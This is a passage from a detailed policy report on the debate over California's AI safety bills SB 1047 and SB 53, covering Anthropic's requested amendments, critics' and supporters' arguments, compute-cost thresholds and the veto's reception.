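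In the July version, the state could seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onwards, even if it had hurt no one, but a court could issue an injunction only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The August amendments removed that condition for injunctions and applied it to fines, at least the large ones based on the cost of training. So when Anthropic wrote that the Attorney General "retains" the authority to seek injunctions, it missed that the amendments had widened that authority.

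Calvin explained that general California law still limited injunctions to wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". The Attorney General would therefore have had to persuade a judge that an injunction was justified before forcing a company to change its tests.

If a developer had spent $150 million on computing power and never written an SSP, the July text would have let the state seek a fine of up to $15 million for that alone. Under the final text, without harm or an imminent threat, the state could have asked a court to order the developer to write one, but could not have sought that fine. Anthropic had been willing to let the state enforce this duty before harm occurred, so Wiener gave up more on fines for a missing SSP than Anthropic had asked.

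However, harm did not have to be catastrophic to allow a fine, and theft of property counted. On a plain reading, that could include theft of the model itself through careless security. The state could also fine cloud companies for breaking the customer-check rules, and auditors for serious misconduct, before anyone suffered harm. The fine for a cloud company's first violation was capped at $50,000, and later violations could bring larger fines.

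### The amendments that made the bill stricter

In its July letter, Anthropic did not mention outside audits, which the bill then required from 2028. The August amendments moved the start date to 2026, replaced optional guidance for auditors with binding rules, and added penalties for auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations. They also expanded the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine, adding experts on weapons of mass destruction, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and AI safety.

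Another change narrowed an exception for developers. The July version excluded harm from dangerous information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. The final bill kept this exception only if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information. Calvin gave the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers to help someone release a biological weapon. The developer could still be responsible even if each paper was public, because only an expert could have combined them.

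But Wiener narrowed developers' liability by changing "enabled" to "materially enabled" in the definition of critical harm. The original developer would not be liable if a criminal turned its safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built the dangerous one from scratch.

### "Benefits likely outweigh its costs"

On 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote, Anthropic (2024) assessed the amended bill in a letter to Newsom signed by Amodei. Anthropic placed the bill about halfway between the original version and its own proposal. It called the new version "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

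Wiener met about half of Anthropic's requests, but the requests were not equally important. Anthropic's main objections in July had been to fines before any harm had occurred and to the new agency, and Wiener made large concessions on both. Most of what he refused concerned matters that Anthropic had treated as secondary. This helps explain why Anthropic narrowly favored the bill.

Anthropic saw three main benefits. Companies would have to adopt an SSP and be honest about it; some still had none, and others had been vague about theirs. Clearer liability would encourage developers to prevent others from misusing their models. Companies would also have a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in making models more powerful, because a weak plan could count against them in court. Anthropic thought serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and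 that companies like itself could manage the cost of compliance.

Anthropic's chief remaining worry was that the state might prescribe precautions indirectly, through the audits. Suppose the Government Operations Agency publishes guidance that recommends a particular test for biological risk, and a developer uses a different test that it considers better. The guidance is not binding, but the agency also writes the binding rules for auditors, who must check whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty of reasonable care. An auditor might treat the missing test as a violation, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send one to the Attorney General, who could then sue. Anthropic's best understanding was that the system would not lead to such unnecessary enforcement, but it found the wording too ambiguous to rule it out.

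Anthropic also thought the power to seek injunctions could lead to overreach, and it repeated its complaints about customer checks, reporting deadlines and whistleblower rules. It expected these burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously and not for unrelated goals.

### Three principles for regulation

In most of the rest of the letter, Anthropic gave advice on regulating advanced AI that applied whether or not SB 1047 became law. AI was advancing so fast, it said, that the public needed protection soon, but methods of reducing risk were still changing for the same reason. It thought adaptable rules were the best way to deal with both problems, and it named three things that any such framework needed.

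Anthropic wanted transparency so that the public and lawmakers could check whether companies followed their safety plans and what their tests had found. It recognised that with transparency alone, a company could announce a very weak plan and face only public disapproval, so it also wanted incentives to make plans effective. Liability was one option, but Anthropic also suggested two alternatives, regulating insurance and creating private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes.

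Anthropic thought prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense in as little as two or three years, once companies had learned what worked. But it also estimated that dangerous misuse might arrive in one year. Models could therefore become dangerous before the state knew what to require, and during that period Anthropic's approach would depend on companies responding to the incentives.

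The remaining principle was to "minimize collateral damage". Anthropic feared that people would come to associate rules against catastrophic risk with "burdensome or illogical rules", and called this one of the worst things that could happen to the field. It blamed much of the opposition to SB 1047 on the bill's proponents, who had "underrated this issue until very late in the process". In July it had similarly attributed the opposition largely to provisions that were not needed for the bill's core safety measures.

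The uniform pricing rule is a good example of what Anthropic meant. It had no clear connection to mass casualties, yet it gave cloud companies and developers a reason to fight the bill. But removing it won over few opponents. On the day Wiener announced the amendments, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes seemed to be "more about optics than substance". Ball also kept his central objections. By August many opponents may have been too committed to reconsider, which would fit Anthropic's complaint about timing. Or they may have objected to the core safety provisions themselves, in which case narrowing the bill would not have satisfied them.

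### Why the letter was less than an endorsement

Anthropic offered Newsom the "pros and cons" of SB 1047 to help him decide, but never wrote that it supported the bill or asked him to sign it. This was consistent with its July commitment, since Wiener had not made all the changes and Anthropic was free to withhold its support. The following year, Anthropic backed Wiener's SB 53, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the bill's supporters.

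The August letter still helped the bill's supporters. Anthropic had a financial interest in light rules and had spent the summer arguing for them, so its statement that the burden was feasible carried more weight than the same claim from an advocacy group. The letter also weakened the argument for leaving the matter to Washington. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be better placed to handle national security threats, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

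## Why some supporters thought the bill too weak

Anthropic's August letter helped SB 1047, but its July letter had disappointed people who wanted strict rules. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely 2024) cites a Vox report that safety groups had expected the company to welcome more oversight. Lovely also quotes an unnamed researcher at a leading AI company, who wrote that safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". That is one person's impression of one workplace, though in September some AI company employees published a statement supporting the bill.

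Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Vox that preventing enforcement until after a catastrophe was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". The comparison overstates SB 1047's strength. A drug company needs approval from the FDA, the US drug regulator, before it can sell a new medicine, whereas even the July bill let developers release a model without state approval. Anthropic wanted to remove the state's narrower power to sue over a poor safety plan before anyone was hurt.

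Tegmark also accused Anthropic of a "cynical procedural move". He said its amendments touched on the jurisdiction of every committee in the legislature, which would give each of them another chance to kill the bill. The bill instead went straight from Wicks's committee to the Assembly floor.

Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that mainly wants companies to disclose what data they train on. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they likened the amended bill to holding an offshore oil company accountable for negligence only after a spill. They overstated the bill's limits when they wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only after harm, because the final bill also allowed fines when a threat was imminent and injunctions at any time.

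Wiener was more welcoming than either. He told Lovely that his team liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, but he was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement altogether. Lovely's article appeared on 15 August, the day Wiener announced the amendments that restricted fines and widened injunctions. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quoted him as saying that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed Anthropic's core concerns.

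### Did Anthropic's requests fit its own fears?

A LessWrong user who reviewed each request in Anthropic's July letter thought a company mainly concerned with preventing human extinction would have asked for different changes. Anthropic wanted to cut back the state's power to sue over an inadequate plan, the requirement that outsiders be able to repeat a developer's tests, and the broad protection for whistleblowers. These provisions all have drawbacks, but they are easier to justify if the disaster can't be undone, since there would be no second chance to get the precautions right and perhaps no company able to pay for the damage.

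The user doubted that a company could run a test procedure reliably if it could not write the procedure down precisely without a lot of extra work. The user accepted that a large company will eventually have a whistleblower who raises a false alarm about a safe model, but thought it better to limit the harm from false alarms, such as leaked trade secrets, than to stop employees from warning the Attorney General.

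The same user was unsure whether SB 1047 would do more good than harm. Much depended on who would staff the Frontier Model Division, and one rule, on uniform prices for computing power, looked like a favour to one of the co-sponsors. Anthropic's changes would have reduced both the good and the harm the bill could do. The user leaned towards risking the stronger version because, given their view of the risks, a wider range of possible outcomes was probably good.

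This reasoning is sound if the world is otherwise heading for disaster, since a law with large and uncertain effects could then help more than it could harm. Anthropic also expected serious dangers soon, but it put more weight on the chance that bad rules would entrench bad practice. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter replied that poor official guidance would not stop companies from also taking better precautions, so it would mainly waste effort. The commenter guessed that the agency would be worth having even if the chance of good guidance was only 20 to 40 percent. The point about precautions seems right for the companies' own engineers, but it does not address Anthropic's other fear, that pointless rules would discredit the idea of regulating catastrophic risk.

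### How the $100 million threshold would have aged

Some supporters had been unhappy since June, before Anthropic wrote to the committee, because the Assembly had dropped the Senate's clause on models of similar performance and added the $100 million floor.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a clause-by-clause account of the June amendments, Mowshowitz called this change "The Big Flip" because a law that would have tightened over time would now loosen. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, had roughly estimated it at $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older type of chip. Once the price fell below $100 million, the threshold for operations would no longer matter, because any training run that cost more than $100 million would also exceed 10^26 operations.

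A simple calculation shows how quickly the gap could grow. The assumptions are illustrative and are not forecasts:

- In 2024, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million.
- The price of computing power halves every two years.
- Better methods halve the number of operations needed for a given level of performance every year.
- The limit stays at $100 million. (The bill's inflation adjustment would have raised it a little and widened the gap.)

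| | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations that $100 million buys | 1×10^26 | 2×10^26 | 4×10^26 |
| Operations needed for the same performance with 2024 methods | 1×10^26 | 8×10^26 | 64×10^26 |
| Cost of matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations | $100 million | $12.5 million | $1.6 million |

On these assumptions, a model just outside the law's scope in 2028 could perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 64 times the original number of operations. If methods improved half as fast, the factor would still be 16.

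The last row shows that by 2028 the Senate's wording could have covered companies that spent less than $2 million on training. Wiener could then no longer have said that the bill applied only to very large companies. The exemption for harmless models would have freed many of these smaller companies from most duties, but only after they claimed it.

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* raised the possibility that the new $100 million limit would leave SB 1047 "toothless", because companies might never want to spend that much on a single model. They were already releasing mid-sized models that outperformed the largest ones of the previous generation. The article mostly criticized the bill for other reasons, but it shared the worried supporters' concern that a model's danger depends on what it can do rather than what it cost.

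Many supporters could accept the change because they expected the most powerful models to get much more expensive. Mowshowitz also hoped the change would matter little in practice. He reasoned that by 2026, any company that spent only $100 million would be behind a competitor that had spent more. That company could have claimed the exemption under the old text anyway, so the new threshold would save it only some paperwork.

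This works only while the bigger models are harmless. Suppose the leading model can help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer has to write a safety plan and guard the weights, but a few years later another company reaches the same capability for $90 million and needs no plan. A fixed cost threshold is a reasonable way to cover the first company to build something dangerous, but over time it misses more of the companies that follow.

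### What groups that want a pause said

SB 1047 would have let companies train ever larger models if they took reasonable care, so it would not have paused AI development. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, supported the bill anyway. Three days before the Appropriations Committee's hearing, Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI's US organisation, and Felix De Simone asked Californians to contact their representatives. In *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!* (2024), they called it a landmark bill that would reduce existential risk, and hoped it would inspire other states. They warned that lobbying might get it "watered down", which they considered a significant blow to safety.

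PauseAI still supported the bill after Wiener narrowed it at that hearing. In Doom Debates' *SB 1047 AI Regulation Debate* (2024), a podcast published on 26 August, Elmore argues for the bill against Greg Tanaka, a Palo Alto city councilmember. The podcast's description lists PauseAI among the key supporters.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, also regretted the veto of the weakened bill. Its newsletter *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech* called the veto "a disappointing outcome".

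The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, does not appear to have published a position on SB 1047. We cannot infer from its support for a halt whether it thought the bill useful, pointless or harmful.

The groups that did speak thus wanted a stronger law but preferred this one to none. So did some of the bill's most prominent scientific supporters. Bengio and colleagues had called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" on 7 August, eight days before Wiener narrowed it. Bengio and Hinton then signed the academics' letter in favour of the narrower text. Either they did not consider the lost provisions part of that minimum, or they were willing to accept less.

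Eleveld and Jaisimha also worried that a weak law could get in the way of a stronger one. They hoped that SB 1047, if it passed, would be a foundation for later laws, but feared that legislators would neglect AI in future sessions, believing the bill "took care of all that". Elmore and De Simone were counting on the opposite. SB 1047 was vetoed, so neither view was tested on it.

Supporters who wanted to keep the stronger provisions were not well organised to defend them. On LessWrong, under *Tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*, a copy of Elmore and De Simone's appeal, one supporter shared many of the doubts about the bill's details but still thought it right to back the bill. According to another comment, legislators' offices mostly just count calls for and against, so a nuanced message is wasted. But the commenter thought it might have helped if 300 people had called to defend the same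 clause, and wondered whether people worried about existential risk had failed by never agreeing on which clauses to keep. Anthropic, meanwhile, had sent the committee's chair seven pages of specific requests, which may partly explain why it had more influence on the text than people who wanted the bill to be stronger.

### What the concessions bought

Defenders of the concessions usually argued that a weaker law is better than a strong bill that fails. Mowshowitz's account of the June amendments partly supports this, because he thought most of them did the bill little harm or improved it.

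The best of them, in his view, concerned modified models. The earlier text could have made the developer of an open-weight model responsible for unrelated systems that other people later built on top of it. The June text moved responsibility to whoever fine-tuned the model with more than 25 percent of the original computing power, which was close to a fix Mowshowitz had suggested himself. (The fixed thresholds for fine-tuning came later.)

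Wiener also corrected the test for dangerous capabilities. The earlier test was whether a harm would be much harder to cause without any covered model, so a developer could have been faulted for offering help that exempt models already gave. The new test took those models into account.

Mowshowitz was less happy about the shutdown rule, although he thought the amendment only spelled out what the bill had always meant. He pointed out that the rule didn't apply to copies outside a developer's control, which exempted open-weight models because nobody can shut them down, the danger the rule was meant to address.

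Mowshowitz considered only the $100 million floor a severe loss. In return, when critics said the bill would crush academics and small businesses, supporters could simply reply that a company spending $100 million to train one model is not small. He was still angry that Wiener had needed to make the trade. The Senate had just passed the stronger bill overwhelmingly, and he blamed the change on industry lobbyists and false claims about the text.

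It is hard to show that the trade improved the bill's chances. The stronger version had passed the Senate easily, so the greater risk was always a veto by Newsom. Some critics changed their minds after August, but most did not. The $100 million floor did not help with Newsom, whose main complaint was that the bill singled out large and expensive models. He might well have said the same of the Senate version, which also relied on computing power to determine which models it covered.

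Anthropic did not think its requested changes sacrificed safety for votes. In July it promised that they would lead to a "streamlined bill" that still gave developers an incentive to adopt robust safety plans, and in August it thought the amended bill kept the essentials. Tegmark thought the point of the law was to allow enforcement before harm occurred, which Anthropic considered one of the law's main risks.

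Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, was appalled by the passage in the July letter that let sceptics choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in. But he thought the August limits on fines weakened the bill less than it seemed, because lawyers would probably scare most companies into complying anyway. He badly wanted Anthropic to support the amended bill, since one company's caution achieves nothing if its competitors are careless.

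In a later argument on LessWrong, a defender of Anthropic said that the company had tried to turn a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could. A critic asked how Anthropic could have known this, and whether wholehearted support from a leading AI company might have improved the stronger bill's chances. The veto partly supports the defender's claim about the stronger bill, because a governor who rejected the weaker bill would probably have rejected the stronger one too. But it also means that the weaker bill was not viable, at least without more support than Anthropic gave it.

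## Why some who took the risk seriously thought the bill too costly

Tegmark and PauseAI regretted that amendments had weakened SB 1047. Others who took catastrophic risk seriously thought that even the amended bill was too demanding, that it came too early, or that California was the wrong government to regulate AI.

Three legal and policy writers who had such doubts discussed the veto on Lawfare's podcast in October 2024 (*Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues 2024). Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, "absolutely" agreed that the risks were serious. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, put the chance of doom at perhaps 5 percent and said this was still a big problem. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at St. Thomas University and co-director of the Center for Law and AI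 Risk, was sympathetic to many safety arguments, though the dangers he named were to democracy and jobs. He complained that SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community.

Ball had sounded less worried before the veto. In an August essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he listed developments that would change his mind, such as models so dangerous that releasing them without government-mandated testing would be wildly irresponsible. He thought this might happen the following month, in ten years or never. If it did, he wrote, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the "lightest touch" responses.

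That concession makes much of his disagreement with supporters a matter of evidence and timing. Ball wanted policy to respond to known facts, and he counted Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as evidence, but not nearly enough. He wanted strong evidence because the bill would weaken two things he credited with much of the software industry's success: the freedom to release products without permission and the waivers that protect open-source developers from liability. He also doubted that regulators would stop at one step.

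Waiting for known facts works well when harm arrives in small amounts, as it does with faulty consumer products, but badly if the first clear evidence is a disaster. Ball's answer was to look for earlier evidence, and this later shaped his alternative to the bill.

### Vague duties and immature tests

Ball's most persistent objection was that the bill required companies to meet safety standards that did not exist. He illustrated this with an experiment in his Hyperdimensional essay on the first draft, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. He asked GPT-4, in broken English, to help the IT director of a wastewater plant tell employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote a fluent message that a hacker could have used to steal those passwords. The request looked innocent, and the danger depended on how well the plant had trained its staff, which no AI developer could know.

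That draft required a developer to rule out dangerous capabilities before training or else take on a long list of duties. Ball objected that developers can predict a model's scores on standard tests fairly well, but not every ability it will acquire.

The experiment is a weaker argument against the final bill. Legislators had dropped the pre-training finding, and a model has probably not "materially enabled" a disaster by writing an email that any fluent speaker could write. Ball replied on the podcast that nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant either. He had warned in August that "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted as a critical harm, and that nearly any jailbroken model would give them. But instructions counted only if they led to harm on the scale the bill required.

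Frazier's version of the objection is harder to answer. Reasonable care is a familiar legal standard, but a court applying it has to know what a careful company would have done. When a patient sues a surgeon, the court can draw on decades of medical practice. In August 2024, a court hearing a case against an AI company would have had only a handful of safety plans to compare, the oldest less than a year old, and researchers still disagreed about which tests were useful. Wiener had told Frazier in an earlier interview that he did not consider the wording ambiguous. In October, Ball gave the final text some credit, saying that comparing companies' published plans would help clarify the standard.

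Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, also argued that the science was too young. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that developers did not yet have standardised tests to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm. She was not an AI safety supporter as this report uses the term, since she called the catastrophic risks hypothetical and wanted the state to deal with discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes first. Her point about testing does not depend on that view, and Anthropic, which expected the dangers to arrive soon, had made much the same point in July.

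Poor tests make it harder for a company both to obey the law and to know that its model is safe. Anthropic still thought the amended bill was probably worthwhile, partly because it would push companies to improve the tests. Ball was unsure that dangerous models were coming, so he saw the legal uncertainty as a definite drawback and the bill's benefit as speculative.

### Regulating models or conduct

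Ball also thought SB 1047 regulated the wrong thing. Using a weapon of mass destruction or attacking a power grid is already a crime, whether or not the criminal uses AI. He wanted the law to start from such rules about conduct and add new ones only where experience had exposed a gap. He gave the example of deepfakes. Some states already protect people against malicious imitations of their face or voice, others don't, and a short statute could fix that.

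He contrasted this approach with "use-based" regulation, in which the government writes separate AI rules for dentists, plumbers and everyone else. He welcomed Newsom's veto but disliked the reasoning in the veto message, which he feared was a step toward use-based regulation. Rozenshtein was more comfortable with rules for each profession. Lawyers, for instance, must check that a brief written with AI does not cite invented cases.

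Laws about conduct deter people who fear punishment, or let victims recover money afterwards. They do much less about a terrorist who expects to die or a model acting on its own. Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047 and writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked whether California should regulate al-Qaeda if Meta trains a model and al-Qaeda modifies it for terrorism. He was responding to a charitable reading of Newsom's veto, but the question is just as hard for Ball to answer. The developer is often the only party that can reduce the risk and is also likely to obey the law.

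Ball had stronger evidence that the bill would have targeted the wrong models. In September 2024, OpenAI released its o1 models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before they answer. They led several benchmarks, yet Ball thought they had probably not used enough computing power in training to fall under SB 1047. If performance increasingly came from computing power used after training, the bill would have put its costs on the largest training runs and missed some of the most capable systems. Mowshowitz had worried about cheaper training for a similar reason, but he wanted the bill to cover more, while Ball saw the problem as a reason to be cautious about regulating models at all.

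### Passing the pieces separately

Ball said the bill "bites off more than it can chew". It covered advanced models and their modified versions, identity checks at data centres, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, each of which he thought deserved its own careful study.

After the veto, in an essay that Alexander quotes at length, Ball suggested breaking the bill up and named three candidate pieces: audits of the most advanced models, whistleblower protection at the leading companies, and some form of transparency. He expected serious work on any of them to produce something sensible. On the podcast he said he would prefer federal laws but could accept state ones. This softened his position on audits from August, when he had called them a task "best left to the federal government".

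He wanted to start with transparency because it would help provide the evidence he demanded. The argument over SB 1047 was largely about how capable AI would become, and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta knew far more about that than he did. If companies disclosed more, the public could better judge whether stricter rules were necessary. Frazier similarly wanted a legal right for employees to warn the public and a hotline for reporting dangers.

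Alexander was not convinced by Ball's offer. He wrote that supporters had already weakened the bill, and that the big technology companies had ignored the concessions and misrepresented the text. He asked whether any group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker version, and thought Ball had to show that such a group existed. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill centred on disclosure, which suggests that Ball was at least partly right.

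Breaking up the bill would also have had a drawback, because Ball's three pieces left out the duty of reasonable care. Audits, disclosure and whistleblowing help outsiders find out that a company is being careless, but without that duty the state might have learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model and had no new power to stop it.

### Whether the job belonged to Washington

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 mainly on the federal argument. Its letter to Wiener of 21 August 2024, signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing advanced AI safely (OpenAI 2024). Sam Altman, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, had earlier said that the worst case could be "lights out for all of us". OpenAI was therefore a critic that publicly accepted the danger, but the bill would also have regulated it.

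Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security, and that the expertise is in federal agencies. If states competed for the few available specialists, Kwon said, every agency would end up weaker. Kwon also argued that different rules in each state would slow companies down, while one federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China and shape global standards. Kwon accepted a role for states on narrower problems, such as biased hiring software and deepfakes.

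Ball agreed about expertise, noting that the amended bill reserved places on the Board of Frontier Models for specialists in weapons of mass destruction. He took this as an obvious sign that the work belonged with the federal government. He also described a possible conflict with federal law. A developer might test a model for biological risks with federal help and produce classified results, yet California could demand the developer's full safety plan. The bill's exception for conflicts with federal contracts might have covered some of these cases but not necessarily all.

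Wiener told reporters that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right. OpenAI did mention the safety plans, the Attorney General and the new board in its letter, but it objected to a state running them and proposed no changes to what they would do. Wiener also cited support from two national security figures, retired lieutenant general John Shanahan and former Pentagon official Andrew Weber, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*.

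William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI employees, answered the company the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They called the federal efforts that OpenAI praised "woefully inadequate" because none of them protected whistleblowers or stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's own letter largely supports this criticism. It named three bills in Congress that the company supported, and described them respectively as backing the new US AI Safety Institute, widening access to research resources, and strengthening the AI workforce. None of these descriptions mentions a safety duty for developers.

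Saunders and Kokotajlo added that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful rules and could override California's law if it ever did. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Wiener said he would welcome that if the federal law was strong. This answers much of the worry about a patchwork of state laws, since a state law can fill the gap until a national one replaces it. But companies would still have to comply in the meantime, and they could face several conflicting state laws if Congress never acts.

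Anthropic reached the same conclusion as the two former employees but argued for it more calmly. It doubted that Congress would act before serious misuse became possible. It also suggested that California could address the shortage of expertise by using, in its own rules, the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute would probably publish. Anthropic and OpenAI kept to their positions the following year. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while saying it would rather have federal rules, and OpenAI again urged Newsom to favour national consistency.

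The federal argument is strong as a claim about which government would do the job best. But it justified vetoing SB 1047 only if there was some prospect of federal action, and OpenAI offered little reason to expect any. Some members of Congress had opposed the bill because it came from a state. Frazier, who also disliked a patchwork of state laws, challenged them to "prove it" by passing legislation themselves.

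### What compliance would have cost

Anthropic (2024) gave the most useful testimony about cost, because it would have had to pay. It told Newsom that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", given the importance of averting catastrophic misuse. It thought the thresholds would largely exempt smaller companies, and said the amendments had greatly reduced its worry about harm to innovation.

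Anthropic already had a safety plan and people to run it, so SB 1047 would mainly have added audits, records, signed statements and incident reports. A company starting from nothing would have paid more. Neither Ball's essays nor OpenAI's letter put a dollar figure on these costs. Suppose, for illustration, that staff, lawyers and auditors cost $10 million a year. That would equal 1 percent of the cost of training a $1 billion model, but almost 7 percent for a $150 million model. Even on that assumption, companies that train such models could tolerate the expense.

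Critics worried more about the bill's other effects than about what developers would spend on compliance. Ball, for example, described a safeguard that makes a model harder to misuse but also less capable. The bill required reasonable precautions without saying how much performance a developer had to give up for them. He concluded that SB 1047 would probably make AI worse even if it made AI safer, and he wasn't confident that it would.

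OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Saunders and Kokotajlo called such fears "contrived", and said OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act without carrying it out. They also repeated the point that a company could not escape the bill by moving away. Ball accepted this, but argued that a state law that reached every major developer in the country was "approximately federal". The bill's reach made an exodus less likely, but it strengthened the case that Congress should have written the rules.

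Lofgren's better example of how a company might react was Meta, which had recently decided not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there. A developer can stay where it is and withhold a product, leaving users without it. But one company's decision about one model in Europe is weak evidence of what would have happened in California.

### What the stock market showed

Alexander proposed a test that did not rely on anyone's testimony. If SB 1047 was going to devastate the AI industry, its defeat should have made AI companies more valuable. Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday, so investors could first react on Monday. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, about the same as the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies.

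Some readers objected that investors had already expected a veto. Alexander answered that bettors on prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law the day before the veto. Share prices should therefore still have been lower by about a third of the damage investors expected from the law, and should have risen by that amount after the veto.

His reasoning also shows how large the damage had to be for anyone to notice it. The table applies his reasoning to a company worth $2 trillion, roughly Alphabet's value at the time.

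| Loss of value if the bill became law | In dollars | Expected rise after the veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $2 billion | 0.03 percent |
| 1 percent | $20 billion | 0.3 percent |
| 10 percent | $200 billion | 3.4 percent |
| 30 percent | $600 billion | 11 percent |

Shares in large technology companies often move by 1 percent in a day for unrelated reasons. Losses as large as those in the last two rows would probably have been visible across four companies, so the test is good evidence that investors did not expect the bill to devastate these companies. But the test could easily have missed a loss of $2 billion per company, which is twenty times the bill's $100 million training threshold.

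The choice of companies limits the test further. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and Microsoft sells many products besides AI, so a law could badly damage their work on advanced models without moving their share prices much. Alexander's four companies did not include Meta, the large listed company with the most at stake in open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned, so they had no public share price.

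Alexander argued that a Californian rule can move a share price, citing two other commentators' figure that Uber's shares rose 35 percent after the state's voters relaxed its rules on gig workers. But that vote concerned the cost of Uber's drivers, which is central to its business. It also took place on the day of the 2020 presidential election, when investors had other news to react to. The comparison may be a fair response to opponents who predicted ruin, but it is little help in judging a law with moderate costs.

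Alexander thought the test covered startups too, because Nvidia sells them chips and would have suffered if the startups had. Nvidia's shares rose less than the Nasdaq. But much of its revenue comes from a few very large customers, so trouble among startups would hardly affect its share price. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing open models to avoid liability, leaving small companies without models they could not afford to build themselves. Those companies might then have paid a large company for access to a similar model running on the same Nvidia chips, and Nvidia would have lost little.

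Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was also reportedly starting an AI company, argued that SB 1047 would hurt academics because they depend on models that others release. If she was right, some university experiments would never have been run, but investors had no reason to factor that loss into share prices on Monday morning.

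## How positions changed on SB 53

Fei-Fei Li had more influence over SB 53 than over SB 1047. After the SB 1047 veto, Newsom asked her to lead a group of experts on advanced AI with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Wiener told KQED that he had written SB 53 to match the group's findings.

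### What the working group recommended

The group did not endorse any bill. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the group's approach as "trust, but verify". Developers know the most about what their models can do, so the group wanted them to disclose the risks they find and how they address them. It pointed to the tobacco industry, which had hidden its own evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

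The bill analysis *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the report at length. The group recommended requiring developers to report dangerous incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It suggested protecting employees who warn in good faith about a risk even when their employer has broken no law, since releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy might not be illegal. It also wanted outsiders to evaluate companies' safety measures.

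The group advised lawmakers to consider marginal risk when deciding which models to regulate. Marginal risk is the danger AI adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. The group doubted that any single threshold would work, and it wanted the state to be able to change thresholds and, if necessary, measure something else.

The group, co-led by one of the best-known academic critics of SB 1047, also reported that evidence had grown since its March draft that models could help novices with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of the models. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 nine months earlier, partly because he wanted regulation to follow the evidence.

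### How the bill shrank

SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0 and the Assembly's privacy committee 10 to 0. As in 2024, Wiener then made large concessions to opponents in the Assembly. By 5 September, a week before the deadline for passing bills, he had made these changes, among others:

- He removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- He cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
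- He raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- He took whistleblower protection away from contractors, who include outside testers and auditors.
- He replaced the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer with yearly advice to the legislature from the Department of Technology.
- He let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

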